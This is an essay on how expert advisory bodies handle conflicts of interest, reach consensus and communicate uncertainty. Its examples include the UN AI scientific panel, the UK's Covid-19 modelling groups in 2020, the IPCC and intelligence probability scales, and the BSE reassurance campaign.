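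Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they object that readers cannot check for it. They also note that the report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, without explaining how the panel ranked its topics. The critics disclose ties of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Readers can take these ties into account, and could do the same for the panel's members if the panel published the same information about them.

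Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*, a report by the Slovak news agency SITA, names Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. Google DeepMind builds some of the models the panel has to assess, whereas Tadesse's laboratory applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. A published declaration would let readers see such differences among the four members.

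The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It also says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, which does not direct the scientific work. This arrangement still looks awkward because, according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to that office, which has its own policy aims.

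In June 2026 the European Union asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa replied that the membership was balanced, members served as individuals, any member could challenge the wording and have their dissent stay visible, and the panel would keep engaging with every region. These are useful protections against one faction taking over the text, but they don't establish what a member must do when a discussion turns to their own employer.

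The UN panel's independence may be better protected than her answer suggested. Kahl (2026) cites the panel as a good example in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay generally critical of how governments manage experts' overlapping roles. He says the UN assessed declarations before nominating members and agreed remedies where necessary, including recusal, which keeps a member out of matters in which they have an interest. If so, the UN could answer much of the criticism by publishing those remedies.

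The dispute sharpened on 25 September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier AI developers. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that anyone changed a finding, and an organisation has to identify conflicts before it can manage them. Still, a donor with money in an AI company could gain from a lenient report. To judge how much influence such a donor might have, readers would need the amounts and conditions that Tucker and colleagues had asked for in July.

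Members can have ties through their other advisory work as well as financial ones. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI. Kahl points out that Bengio joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, and Kahl alleges no wrongdoing. He is concerned that each institution checks its own appointment and nobody checks the combination of roles. The advice itself can also overlap. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, so a government should not treat agreement between the two as wholly independent confirmation.

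### Whether to exclude industry scientists

The usual argument for including company scientists is that they know things nobody else does. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels draw on private-sector insights, provided the panels preserve their integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. SAGE's modelling subgroup included a scientist from the drug company GSK, who was listed as contributing in a personal capacity. The argument is stronger for AI because companies hold so much of the evidence.

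Others want a firmer separation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and oil industries to argue for binding rules on contact between government and industry. European Commission (2025) rules similarly state that experts on the EU's scientific panel on AI should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models.

Confidentiality duties weaken the case for giving company employees seats on the panel. Employees who serve in a personal capacity usually still owe these duties to their employer, so their membership does not by itself give the panel access to unpublished test results. A legal duty on companies to give the panel those results would be more effective. Employees can still contribute experience of building and testing these systems, and a sense of which published claims to doubt. Without any of this, the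 panel's drafts would probably contain more mistakes.

The appearance of a conflict of interest can also reduce trust in sound advice. Asked at a UN event in September 2026 about public warnings from former AI company employees, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa and Bengio made broadly similar appeals for a calmer discussion at the same event. But a listener who knew that Barral worked for Google DeepMind could reasonably give her remark less weight, even if she would have said the same as a professor.

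Four company scientists on a panel of 40 could not win a vote by themselves, but they would have more influence if the panel worked by consensus, because a few persistent objections can soften a sentence. The European Medicines Agency's use of expert witnesses suggests a way to keep most of their knowledge without giving companies that influence. Company scientists would answer the panel's questions and correct factual errors in its drafts, in writing and on the record, and the members would write the conclusions without them. This would not address the influence of companies on panel members from universities whose research they fund, and there are a great many such academics in AI.

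## Reaching a consensus statement within days

In early 2020 the modellers of SPI-M-O had to agree on estimates within days, although nobody could yet count the infections. One was the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of infections to double. The group revised this estimate between February and late March. Its dated statements are now public, so outsiders can check what a quick consensus got right and wrong.

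### From several models to one statement

The process started with a question. On 3 February, for example, SPI-M-O had to consider whether any combination of measures would delay the start of a UK pandemic, or its peak, by a month. SPI-M-O answered in its *Statement on the impact of possible interventions to delay the spread* (2020) that this depended heavily on how the virus spread, which scientists still understood poorly.

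Teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere worked separately, each with its own model and assumptions about, for example, how long people stay infectious. They brought their results to meetings, where, according to Hallett, participants compared, challenged and discussed them. If two results differed, other participants could ask whether the teams had used different data or built their models differently. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement* (2020) of 10 February drew on modelling from several groups for its view of the epidemic in Wuhan.

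The group then agreed on a range, at first apparently by discussion. Later in 2020, government statisticians used a formula to combine the teams' estimates of R. The formula gave more weight to the more precise estimates and widened the range when the teams disagreed.

The drafters wrote up the result in short numbered paragraphs under a date. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, marked major changes since the previous statement in red, so readers did not have to compare the two line by line. The chairs, acting on the members' behalf, approved the February statement on delaying measures. This was probably faster than collecting everyone's agreement, but it gave members less chance to object to the wording.

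SAGE then discussed SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) the day after its date. Dame Angela McLean, who became a co-chair of the modelling group in late March, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she sometimes presented its consensus to SAGE when her fellow co-chair, Graham Medley, was away. Other modellers relied on the chairs to present their views there. Steven Riley confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023) that early in the pandemic he attended SPI-M-O but not SAGE.

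SAGE's secretariat wrote minutes that combined the modelling with other evidence. The chief scientific and medical advisers, Vallance and Whitty, signed off the minutes and briefed the prime minister. The modellers, SAGE and the two advisers each had a chance to change how a number was expressed before it reached him.

Medley estimated that reaching a consensus added at most two calendar days, which Hallett thought worthwhile. Infections that double every three days grow by about 60 per cent in two days, so the delay was a drawback, but a confident mistake by a single team could have been worse.

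### The doubling time from February to March 2020

If infections double every *d* days, then after *t* days there are 2^(*t*/*d*) times as many. After 14 days, 1,000 infections would become about 7,000 if they double every five days, and about 25,000 if they double every three days.

SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), dated 3 February, put the doubling time in Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, at 3 to 5 days. The *Consensus statement* of 10 February 2020 gave the same range, and the *Consensus statement* of 17 February 2020 specified that it applied to the earlier stages of the outbreak. On 2 March, SPI-M-O's best estimate for Wuhan was 4 to 6 days. Its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March, reported that cases in UK intensive care were doubling every 3 to 5 days.

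| Date in 2020 | What was doubling | Doubling time | Growth over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Cases in Hubei | 3–5 days | 7 to 25 times |
| 10 February | Cases in Hubei | 3–5 days | 7 to 25 times |
| 17 February | Cases in Hubei, earlier stages | 3–5 days | 7 to 25 times |
| 2 March | Cases in Wuhan | 4–6 days | 5 to 11 times |
| 20 March | Cases in UK intensive care | 3–5 days | 7 to 25 times |

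The modellers' first range for the doubling time was better than the one they gave in March. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, later estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days until social distancing slowed the spread. The February range included that figure. The range of 2 March did not, although by then the modellers thought it highly likely that the virus was already spreading in the UK.

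Other official papers from the period used slower figures. A table by SAGE's secretariat, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2025), gave 4 to 5 days for China. The blog julesandjames (2023), which is very critical of SAGE, recalls that SAGE's minutes contained figures around 5 to 6 days.

The slower figures may have been calculated from other estimates. If each infected person infects R others after an average of *g* days, infections double roughly every *g* × ln 2 / ln R days. Imperial's paper for the 16 March meeting, listed in *SAGE meetings, March 2020* (2022), used a *g* of 6.5 days. With R between 2 and 3, the range SPI-M-O gave for Wuhan, the formula gives doubling times of about 4 to 6.5 days. Several teams could have reached similar answers because they used the same inputs, which would make their agreement weaker evidence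 than it looked.

The modellers had little better data than confirmed cases. On 3 February they estimated that China had at least ten times as many cases as it had confirmed. Undercounting does not distort the doubling time if doctors find a constant share of cases, because confirmed cases then grow at the same rate as infections. But confirmed cases grow faster than infections if testing expands during the outbreak, and slower if it breaks down.

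UK data were slow to arrive. On 10 February, SPI-M-O expected no results from Public Health England's real-time model until the virus had been spreading in the UK for several weeks (*Consensus view on the impact of mass school closures*, 2020). SAGE's minutes for 13 March recorded that data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late and that there were more cases than SAGE had expected.

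Intensive-care figures gave a clearer picture by 20 March, because hospitals were likely to test very sick patients even when tests were scarce. But those patients had caught the virus weeks before. The group warned that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions, and that London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day. Over three weeks, cases grow about 18-fold if they double every five days and 128-fold if they double every three days, so a government that underestimates how fast cases are growing will overestimate how long it can safely wait.

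SAGE discussed SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19), 20 March 2020* (2020) on Monday 23 March, three days after the statement was dated. Boris Johnson announced the lockdown the same day. The chairs may well have passed on the statement's main points over the weekend. The error in the doubling time was only part of the reason for the timing of the lockdown. The government had also underestimated how many people were already infected, and the two errors compounded each other. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett estimated that a lockdown a week earlier would have avoided 48 per cent of first-wave deaths in England.

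After the lockdown, the modellers did not yet have data on its effects. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 25 March, set out two scenarios agreed by a working group, one in which the measures failed and another in which they worked. The group warned that neither was a forecast, because nobody knew how much people would reduce their contacts. On 1 April the effects of the 23 March measures had still not appeared in the data, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus view* (2020). Surveys that tested people at random, including the REACT programme that Riley helped to lead, started only in late April and May. They measured infection directly, without depending on who sought a test or became seriously ill.

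### What the Inquiry found

Hallett concluded in November 2025 that the consensus process had, on balance, worked. It broadened and strengthened the advice, and spared ministers having to choose between competing experts. She was more critical of how the government had asked for advice and of how SAGE had recorded it.

According to Vallance, officials overwhelmed SPI-M-O with over-detailed questions. The lack of clear objectives was a problem in Wales too. Robert Hoyle, an adviser there, asked at his first meeting what the strategy was and was told it was essentially to reduce harm. He was never convinced that it became any clearer. From December 2020 the head of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of what was politically conceivable.

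Some witnesses also worried that the range of people in the discussion was too narrow. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, thought that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Vallance accepted that there had been a tendency to appoint experts who were already known. But other epidemic modellers might not have helped to estimate the doubling time if they had used the same Chinese data, and a doctor from an Italian hospital might have been more useful in early March.

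SAGE's practice of giving a single view dated from a 2010 review of the response to swine flu, in which Dame Deirdre Hine recommended that governments receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". McLean told the Inquiry that consensus was not the same as compromise, and Whitty described it as a central view with an indication, where necessary, of the spread around it. The minutes often left out the spread, only occasionally gave levels of confidence, and left out minority opinions altogether. Whitty thought SAGE should have given levels of confidence more thoroughly from the beginning.

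Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, argued that reporting a single view gives policymakers too few options and steers them towards a particular policy. Whitty replied that decision-makers could hear the range of opinion in other ways, because he and Vallance described it when briefing the prime minister, and officials could observe SAGE's meetings. Hallett pointed out that a briefing helps only the people who hear it or read a note of it, and she was not sure that officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes.

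Some ministers had trouble understanding the science. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Hallett recommended preparing a short course in scientific and modelling concepts for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency. Presenting the number differently would also help, since "twenty-five times as many infections in a fortnight" is easier to grasp than "a doubling time of three days".

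Ministers also confused scenarios with forecasts. A scenario shows what would follow if certain conditions held, while a forecast states what the modellers expect to happen. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown to the public. Newspapers and some politicians then attacked the modellers when those outcomes did not occur, although the scenarios had assumed no countermeasures. Any warning that prompts action can be criticised unfairly in this way.

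Advisers heard little back. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's behavioural subgroup, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Vallance and Whitty kept the government's internal discussions from SAGE, partly to protect the scientists from political influence. But if experts never learn how a minister understood the range they gave, they can't write the next one more clearly.

Hallett wanted future consensus minutes to state the group's level of confidence, highlight uncertainties and explain their causes. She also suggested that advisers offer ministers a range of options and leave the choice to them. The changes to the minutes were not among her 19 formal recommendations. The Cabinet Office's response of March 2026 focused on those 19 and passed her other findings to policy teams for consideration, which commits it to little. The government had already gone further on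 feedback. Hallett notes that it responded to her first report in January 2025 by proposing two-way feedback between experts and lead officials and more freedom for advisory groups to set their own agendas.

### Structured elicitation

Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to obtain numbers from experts, partly so that senior or talkative people do not decide the answer. In the IDEA protocol, each expert first gives a lowest, highest and best estimate in private, and says how likely the true value is to lie between the lowest and highest. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the group discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these, so the experts don't have to agree.

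Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than the individual ones. The second estimates were also better than the first, so the discussion had helped.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers, but the experts do not. Experts answer each question with a range, and the organisers check how narrow the ranges are and whether they contain the true answer about as often as they should. Experts who do better get more weight in the final average, and those who do badly may get none.

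*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared this weighting with a plain average in 33 studies, using test questions held back from the scoring. Weighting did better in 26 of them on a measure that combined statistical accuracy with narrowness. But its advantage came from narrower ranges, and the plain average was better on statistical accuracy alone. SPI-M-O's range of 2 March was already too narrow to include three days, so a method that rewards narrowness might have made the range worse.

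Testing experts would still be useful, because many are overconfident. In April 2020 Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts to predict four outcomes of the pandemic by the end of the year. For each outcome, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the truth. On average, three of each expert's four ranges should have contained the truth, but only 1.8 did. The researchers defined "expert" broadly, so SPI-M-O's modellers may have done better. The public's ranges were even less reliable than the experts'.

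It is hard to know whether elicitation would have improved the estimate of the doubling time. Private estimates cannot correct an error that every expert makes because they all used the same data. But they might have shown that a few modellers still considered three days likely when the group moved to a range of 4 to 6 days. Nobody can check this from the consensus statements, because they don't include the individual estimates.

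The two rounds of the IDEA protocol could fit into a couple of days if the experts already knew the procedure. Cooke's method needs good test questions, which take longer to write. A standing group such as SPI-M could prepare and answer these questions between emergencies, and would then know before the next epidemic which members tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

### Recorded dissent and assigned challengers

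A group can also add a note to its agreed text recording who disagreed, or at least what they disagreed about. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes how each of its nine members voted on interest rates. *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) found that disagreement in the votes helped to predict later changes in rates. This suggests that recorded dissent can help readers anticipate which way an agreed view may move, which would be useful in provisional advice. It does not show that the dissenters were right about the economy, since the committee's later decisions could also have been wrong.

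Sir Jonathan Van-Tam gave the Inquiry the best argument against passing disagreements to ministers. He said a prime minister given several opinions by the chief advisers would simply ask which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's view. Naming dissenting scientists could also expose them to abuse, though a group can describe a minority view without naming anyone.

Johnson heard dissenting views even though SAGE's minutes left them out. On 20 September 2020 he met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. If the minutes had set out the main disagreements and SAGE's reasons for its conclusion, he would have had something to compare these scientists' arguments with.

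Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) object in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* that Hallett does not explore why scientific advisers left faulty assumptions unchallenged. They have long argued against many of the restrictions, so they would probably disagree with her about which assumptions were faulty. Their question is still fair, and it applies to the doubling time.

One answer is to appoint someone to challenge the group. Hallett recommended in her first report, in July 2024, that governments use "red teams" of outsiders to test their emergency planning and the advice behind it. Someone in that role could have asked on 2 March 2020 what would happen if UK infections were doubling every three days, and which data would show it soonest.

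The evidence on assigning someone to challenge a group's view is mixed. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when someone criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than one who was playing a part. Neither study involved scientists working on an epidemic under time pressure, but they suggest that inviting someone who already doubts the group's view is better than asking a loyal member to pretend.

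### The case for one agreed view

Pooling forecasts is often more accurate than relying on one model. Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models' forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. About a third of the models did no better than a simple baseline, so a minister who had chosen one team in advance could easily have chosen badly. A forecast that combined many models was consistently accurate. Pooling works less well when all the models share a mistake, and in February 2020 there were few independent data to reveal one.

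An agreed view also saves time. Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have caused much longer delays and was unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis. That is a good reason not to record every view, but it doesn't justify omitting a disagreement that could change a decision. The Scottish and Welsh advisory groups also aimed for consensus, and they noted in their advice when they could not reach it. In the 2 March statement, SPI-M-O could have kept its estimate that infections in Wuhan doubled every 4 to 6 days and added one sentence warning that UK infections might be doubling every three days.

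## Stating how certain the advice is

A warning on 2 March 2020 that UK infections might be doubling every three days would have been useful, but "might" is vague. One minister could have taken it to mean a one-in-twenty chance and another an even chance, and neither would have known how good the evidence was.

Likelihood is how probable experts judge an outcome to be. Confidence reflects how good the evidence for that judgement is and how far the experts agree. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An epidemiologist asked early in an outbreak whether a virus will reach a particular city by summer may also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, because next week's data could easily move the figure to 10 or 90. A minister who hears only "50 per cent" cannot tell whether the experts' confidence is high or low.

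### The IPCC, intelligence and GRADE scales

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) fixed the meaning of the seven terms that climate scientists use for likelihood. British intelligence analysts have a similar seven-term scale, the "probability yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

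| IPCC term | Probability | UK intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
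| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |

The two scales can define the same word differently. An outcome with an 85 per cent chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "highly likely" on the British intelligence scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so "likely" formally includes outcomes that are almost certain, while the British ranges have gaps between them.

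A statement of likelihood should also give the period it covers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials who compile the UK's register of national risks assess the likelihood of accidents and severe weather over five years, but that of terrorist and cyber attacks over two. A reader who missed this difference could easily rank a flood and an attack in the wrong order.

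To set a confidence level, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and rises with stronger evidence and greater agreement. Authors have some freedom in choosing the level. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings and give no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn readers not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean something like 80 per cent.

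Intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their sources, how rigorously they analysed them, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Considering changeability is useful for provisional advice because analysts can warn that a sound judgement may not last. They explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should separate judgements based on information from those that rest entirely on assumptions.

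Doctors who write treatment guidelines use GRADE, which has four levels of certainty about evidence. The Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy explains them in *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2* roughly as follows:

- High: the authors are very sure that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: they are moderately confident in the estimate, but the true effect could be very different.
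- Low: their confidence is limited, and the true effect may be very different.
- Very low: they have almost no confidence in the estimate and believe the true effect differs greatly from it.

More recent GRADE guidance has reviewers rate how certain they are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, such as the smallest benefit patients would care about. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and observational evidence at low. Reviewers can then use the criteria in the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* to lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, or to raise it if, for instance, the effect is very large.

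GRADE measures confidence in the evidence, not how well a treatment works, so good trials can give high certainty that a drug is useless. Guideline writers generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, according to *Core GRADE 7*. When it is low, they nearly always make the recommendation conditional. In the first weeks of an epidemic, most evidence would be of low or very low certainty, so a body that followed GRADE would issue mainly conditional advice.

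Under the IPCC's rules, a report should normally state the likelihood of an event only when confidence is high or very high. That is reasonable for a report that takes years, but a minister facing a new virus would get no probabilities until the evidence had improved. Intelligence analysts can say "likely, with low confidence", which seems a better model for provisional advice, although people may remember "likely" and forget the low confidence.

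The IPCC's scales have critics too. The article *Confident, likely, or both?* points out that the panel has not updated them since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihoods come from two kinds of statistics that define probability differently. In his view, the likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim under the statistical method used. If he is right, two findings labelled "very likely" may not be equally probable. This is probably acceptable for a minister choosing between policies, but the minister should not rely on small differences in likelihood.

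### A vague warning rewritten

A modelling group in early March 2020 could have written this:

> There is a possibility that the virus is spreading faster in the UK than current estimates suggest.

A calibrated version might read:

> As of 2 March 2020, it is unlikely (25 to 35 per cent) that UK infections are doubling every three days or faster. Our confidence in this estimate is low because it relies mainly on confirmed cases in China. We would raise it if UK intensive-care admissions doubled in under four days. We will review it by 9 March.

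The percentages in the longer version are invented for illustration, since SPI-M-O published no such figures. A one-in-three chance of such fast growth would have justified finding more hospital beds before the review, even though the modellers thought growth that fast was unlikely. Officials can also see from the longer version which data to collect quickly, and anyone who quotes it after 9 March can see that it is due for replacement.

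A calibrated statement is also fairer to the experts. If they give an outcome a 30 per cent chance and it happens, that alone does not make them wrong. Over many such judgements, about three in ten of the outcomes should happen, and outsiders can check whether they do, which would be impossible if the experts had said only that "there is a possibility".

### How readers understand the words

Defining a word does not ensure that people interpret it as defined. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered, and asked them to estimate the probability the authors had intended in each. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range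 beside each term in the sentence.

People generally read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than it intended. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10 per cent, but the median estimate was 33 per cent among people who saw no numbers in the text and 17 per cent among those who did. When volunteers read that it was "very likely" that recent decades had been warmer than any other half-century in the past 500 years, a quarter of them took this to mean a probability below 70 per cent.

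The table of definitions helped only slightly. When volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each of the four main terms could mean, 13.5 per cent of the answers from people with the table fitted the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1 per cent from people without it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 per cent. The wording of the sentences may have added to the misunderstanding, since three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not".

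The result holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey of almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC meant. Printing numbers beside the words improved understanding and reduced differences between languages, which is important for a body that advises many governments. With the numbers, the share who read the terms as intended rose from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FERN's news item on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

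Budescu also wants to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, about 40 per cent of readings fitted ranges based on how Americans use the words, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's own ranges. Part of this gain is automatic, because he widened the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", and more readings fall inside a wider range. Wider ranges are also less informative. Printing the number each time a term is used avoids most of this problem, and Budescu recommends that as well.

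The UK government prefers to express probability in words rather than exact figures such as 55 per cent, because most intelligence does not come from quantitative data and a figure would look too precise. Giving a rough range alongside the word answers most of that objection.

### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

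The researchers measured the effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in its source (0.03). The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and in its source by 0.21. Even on immigration, people's prior views did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

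The team then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent around the headline figure made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

In one of the online experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. They noticed the range but could not tell whether it was wide. So an advisory body should also explain what the range means for the decision, such as whether hospitals would cope if the number turned out to be at the top of it.

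Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with Covid-19 figures. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges did not significantly reduce trust in estimates of current deaths or forecasts of future ones.

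*Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. People who saw a projection of Covid-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. Playing down uncertainty could increase support for policies based on the science, but only in the short term. If the scientists later revised the projection, the gain could shrink or trust could fall.

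The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kreps and Kriner asked about trust in scientists as a group, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked about one number and the people who had produced it. Someone might accept that a particular estimate is honest and still conclude that scientists know less than expected. The American participants were also judging projections that their politicians were fighting over. Forecasts don't seem to explain the difference, because the British study included them and found no such effect.

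An experiment on Covid-19 vaccines is closer to what happens when advice changes. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed a few hundred British adults a government announcement in either certain or uncertain terms, then gave them all conflicting information. The government fared worse among those who had read the certain version. Warning people in advance that advice may change also seems fairly safe. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on economic growth figures in which a note that the estimate was likely to be revised did not affect trust in its source.

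Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. Giving a range may slightly reduce trust at first, but confident advice may reduce it more if the experts later have to change that advice. A body that expects to revise its advice should accept the risk of a small early loss and give a range, rather than saying only that "there is some uncertainty".

### BSE and the word "remote"

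All these experiments were over quickly. The UK government's reassurance about BSE, or mad cow disease, lasted for years before events contradicted it.

Government vets identified BSE, a disease that destroys the brains of cattle, in 1986. Two years later ministers asked a small working party led by Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on it. The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared "remote". It relied heavily on an analogy with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. British people had eaten sheep from infected flocks for about two centuries without apparent harm, and the scientists thought cattle had probably caught BSE from feed containing sheep remains.

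The working party qualified this conclusion by writing that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. It added that it might be a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance, because such diseases can take many years to appear. But it did not say how small a "remote" risk was or how confident it was in that judgement. On today's intelligence yardstick, a "remote chance" can be as high as about 5 per cent. The working party may have meant far less than that, which is an enormous difference for a fatal disease in a country where most people ate beef.

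Ministers and officials kept repeating the word "remote" and mostly dropped the qualifications. In May 1990 a pet cat was found to have died of a similar brain disease, and newspapers reacted with alarm. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely.

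The cat ought to have prompted more doubt. Vets had not recorded such a disease in cats before, although cats had lived alongside scrapie for as long as people had. If BSE could infect an animal that scrapie apparently did not, the analogy with scrapie was weaker. The absence of human cases was not very reassuring so early, because the disease could take a long time to appear. If the 1989 advice had listed infection of a new species among the reasons to revise it, it would have been much harder to keep quoting in 1990.

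In 1988 the government banned the feed thought to spread the disease, and in November 1989 it banned the cattle offal most likely to be infectious from human food in England and Wales. But it had told everyone that the risk was remote, which gave slaughterhouses less reason to take the rules seriously. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

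On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament that scientists had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten young people. The scientists thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease has killed 178 people in the UK.

Lord Phillips, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in October 2000 that the government had believed the risk was remote and had not lied. It had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. He called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the news came. For years, people had cited the Southwood report as scientific certainty, although it was a provisional opinion. Phillips wanted governments to admit uncertainty and trust the public to respond sensibly.

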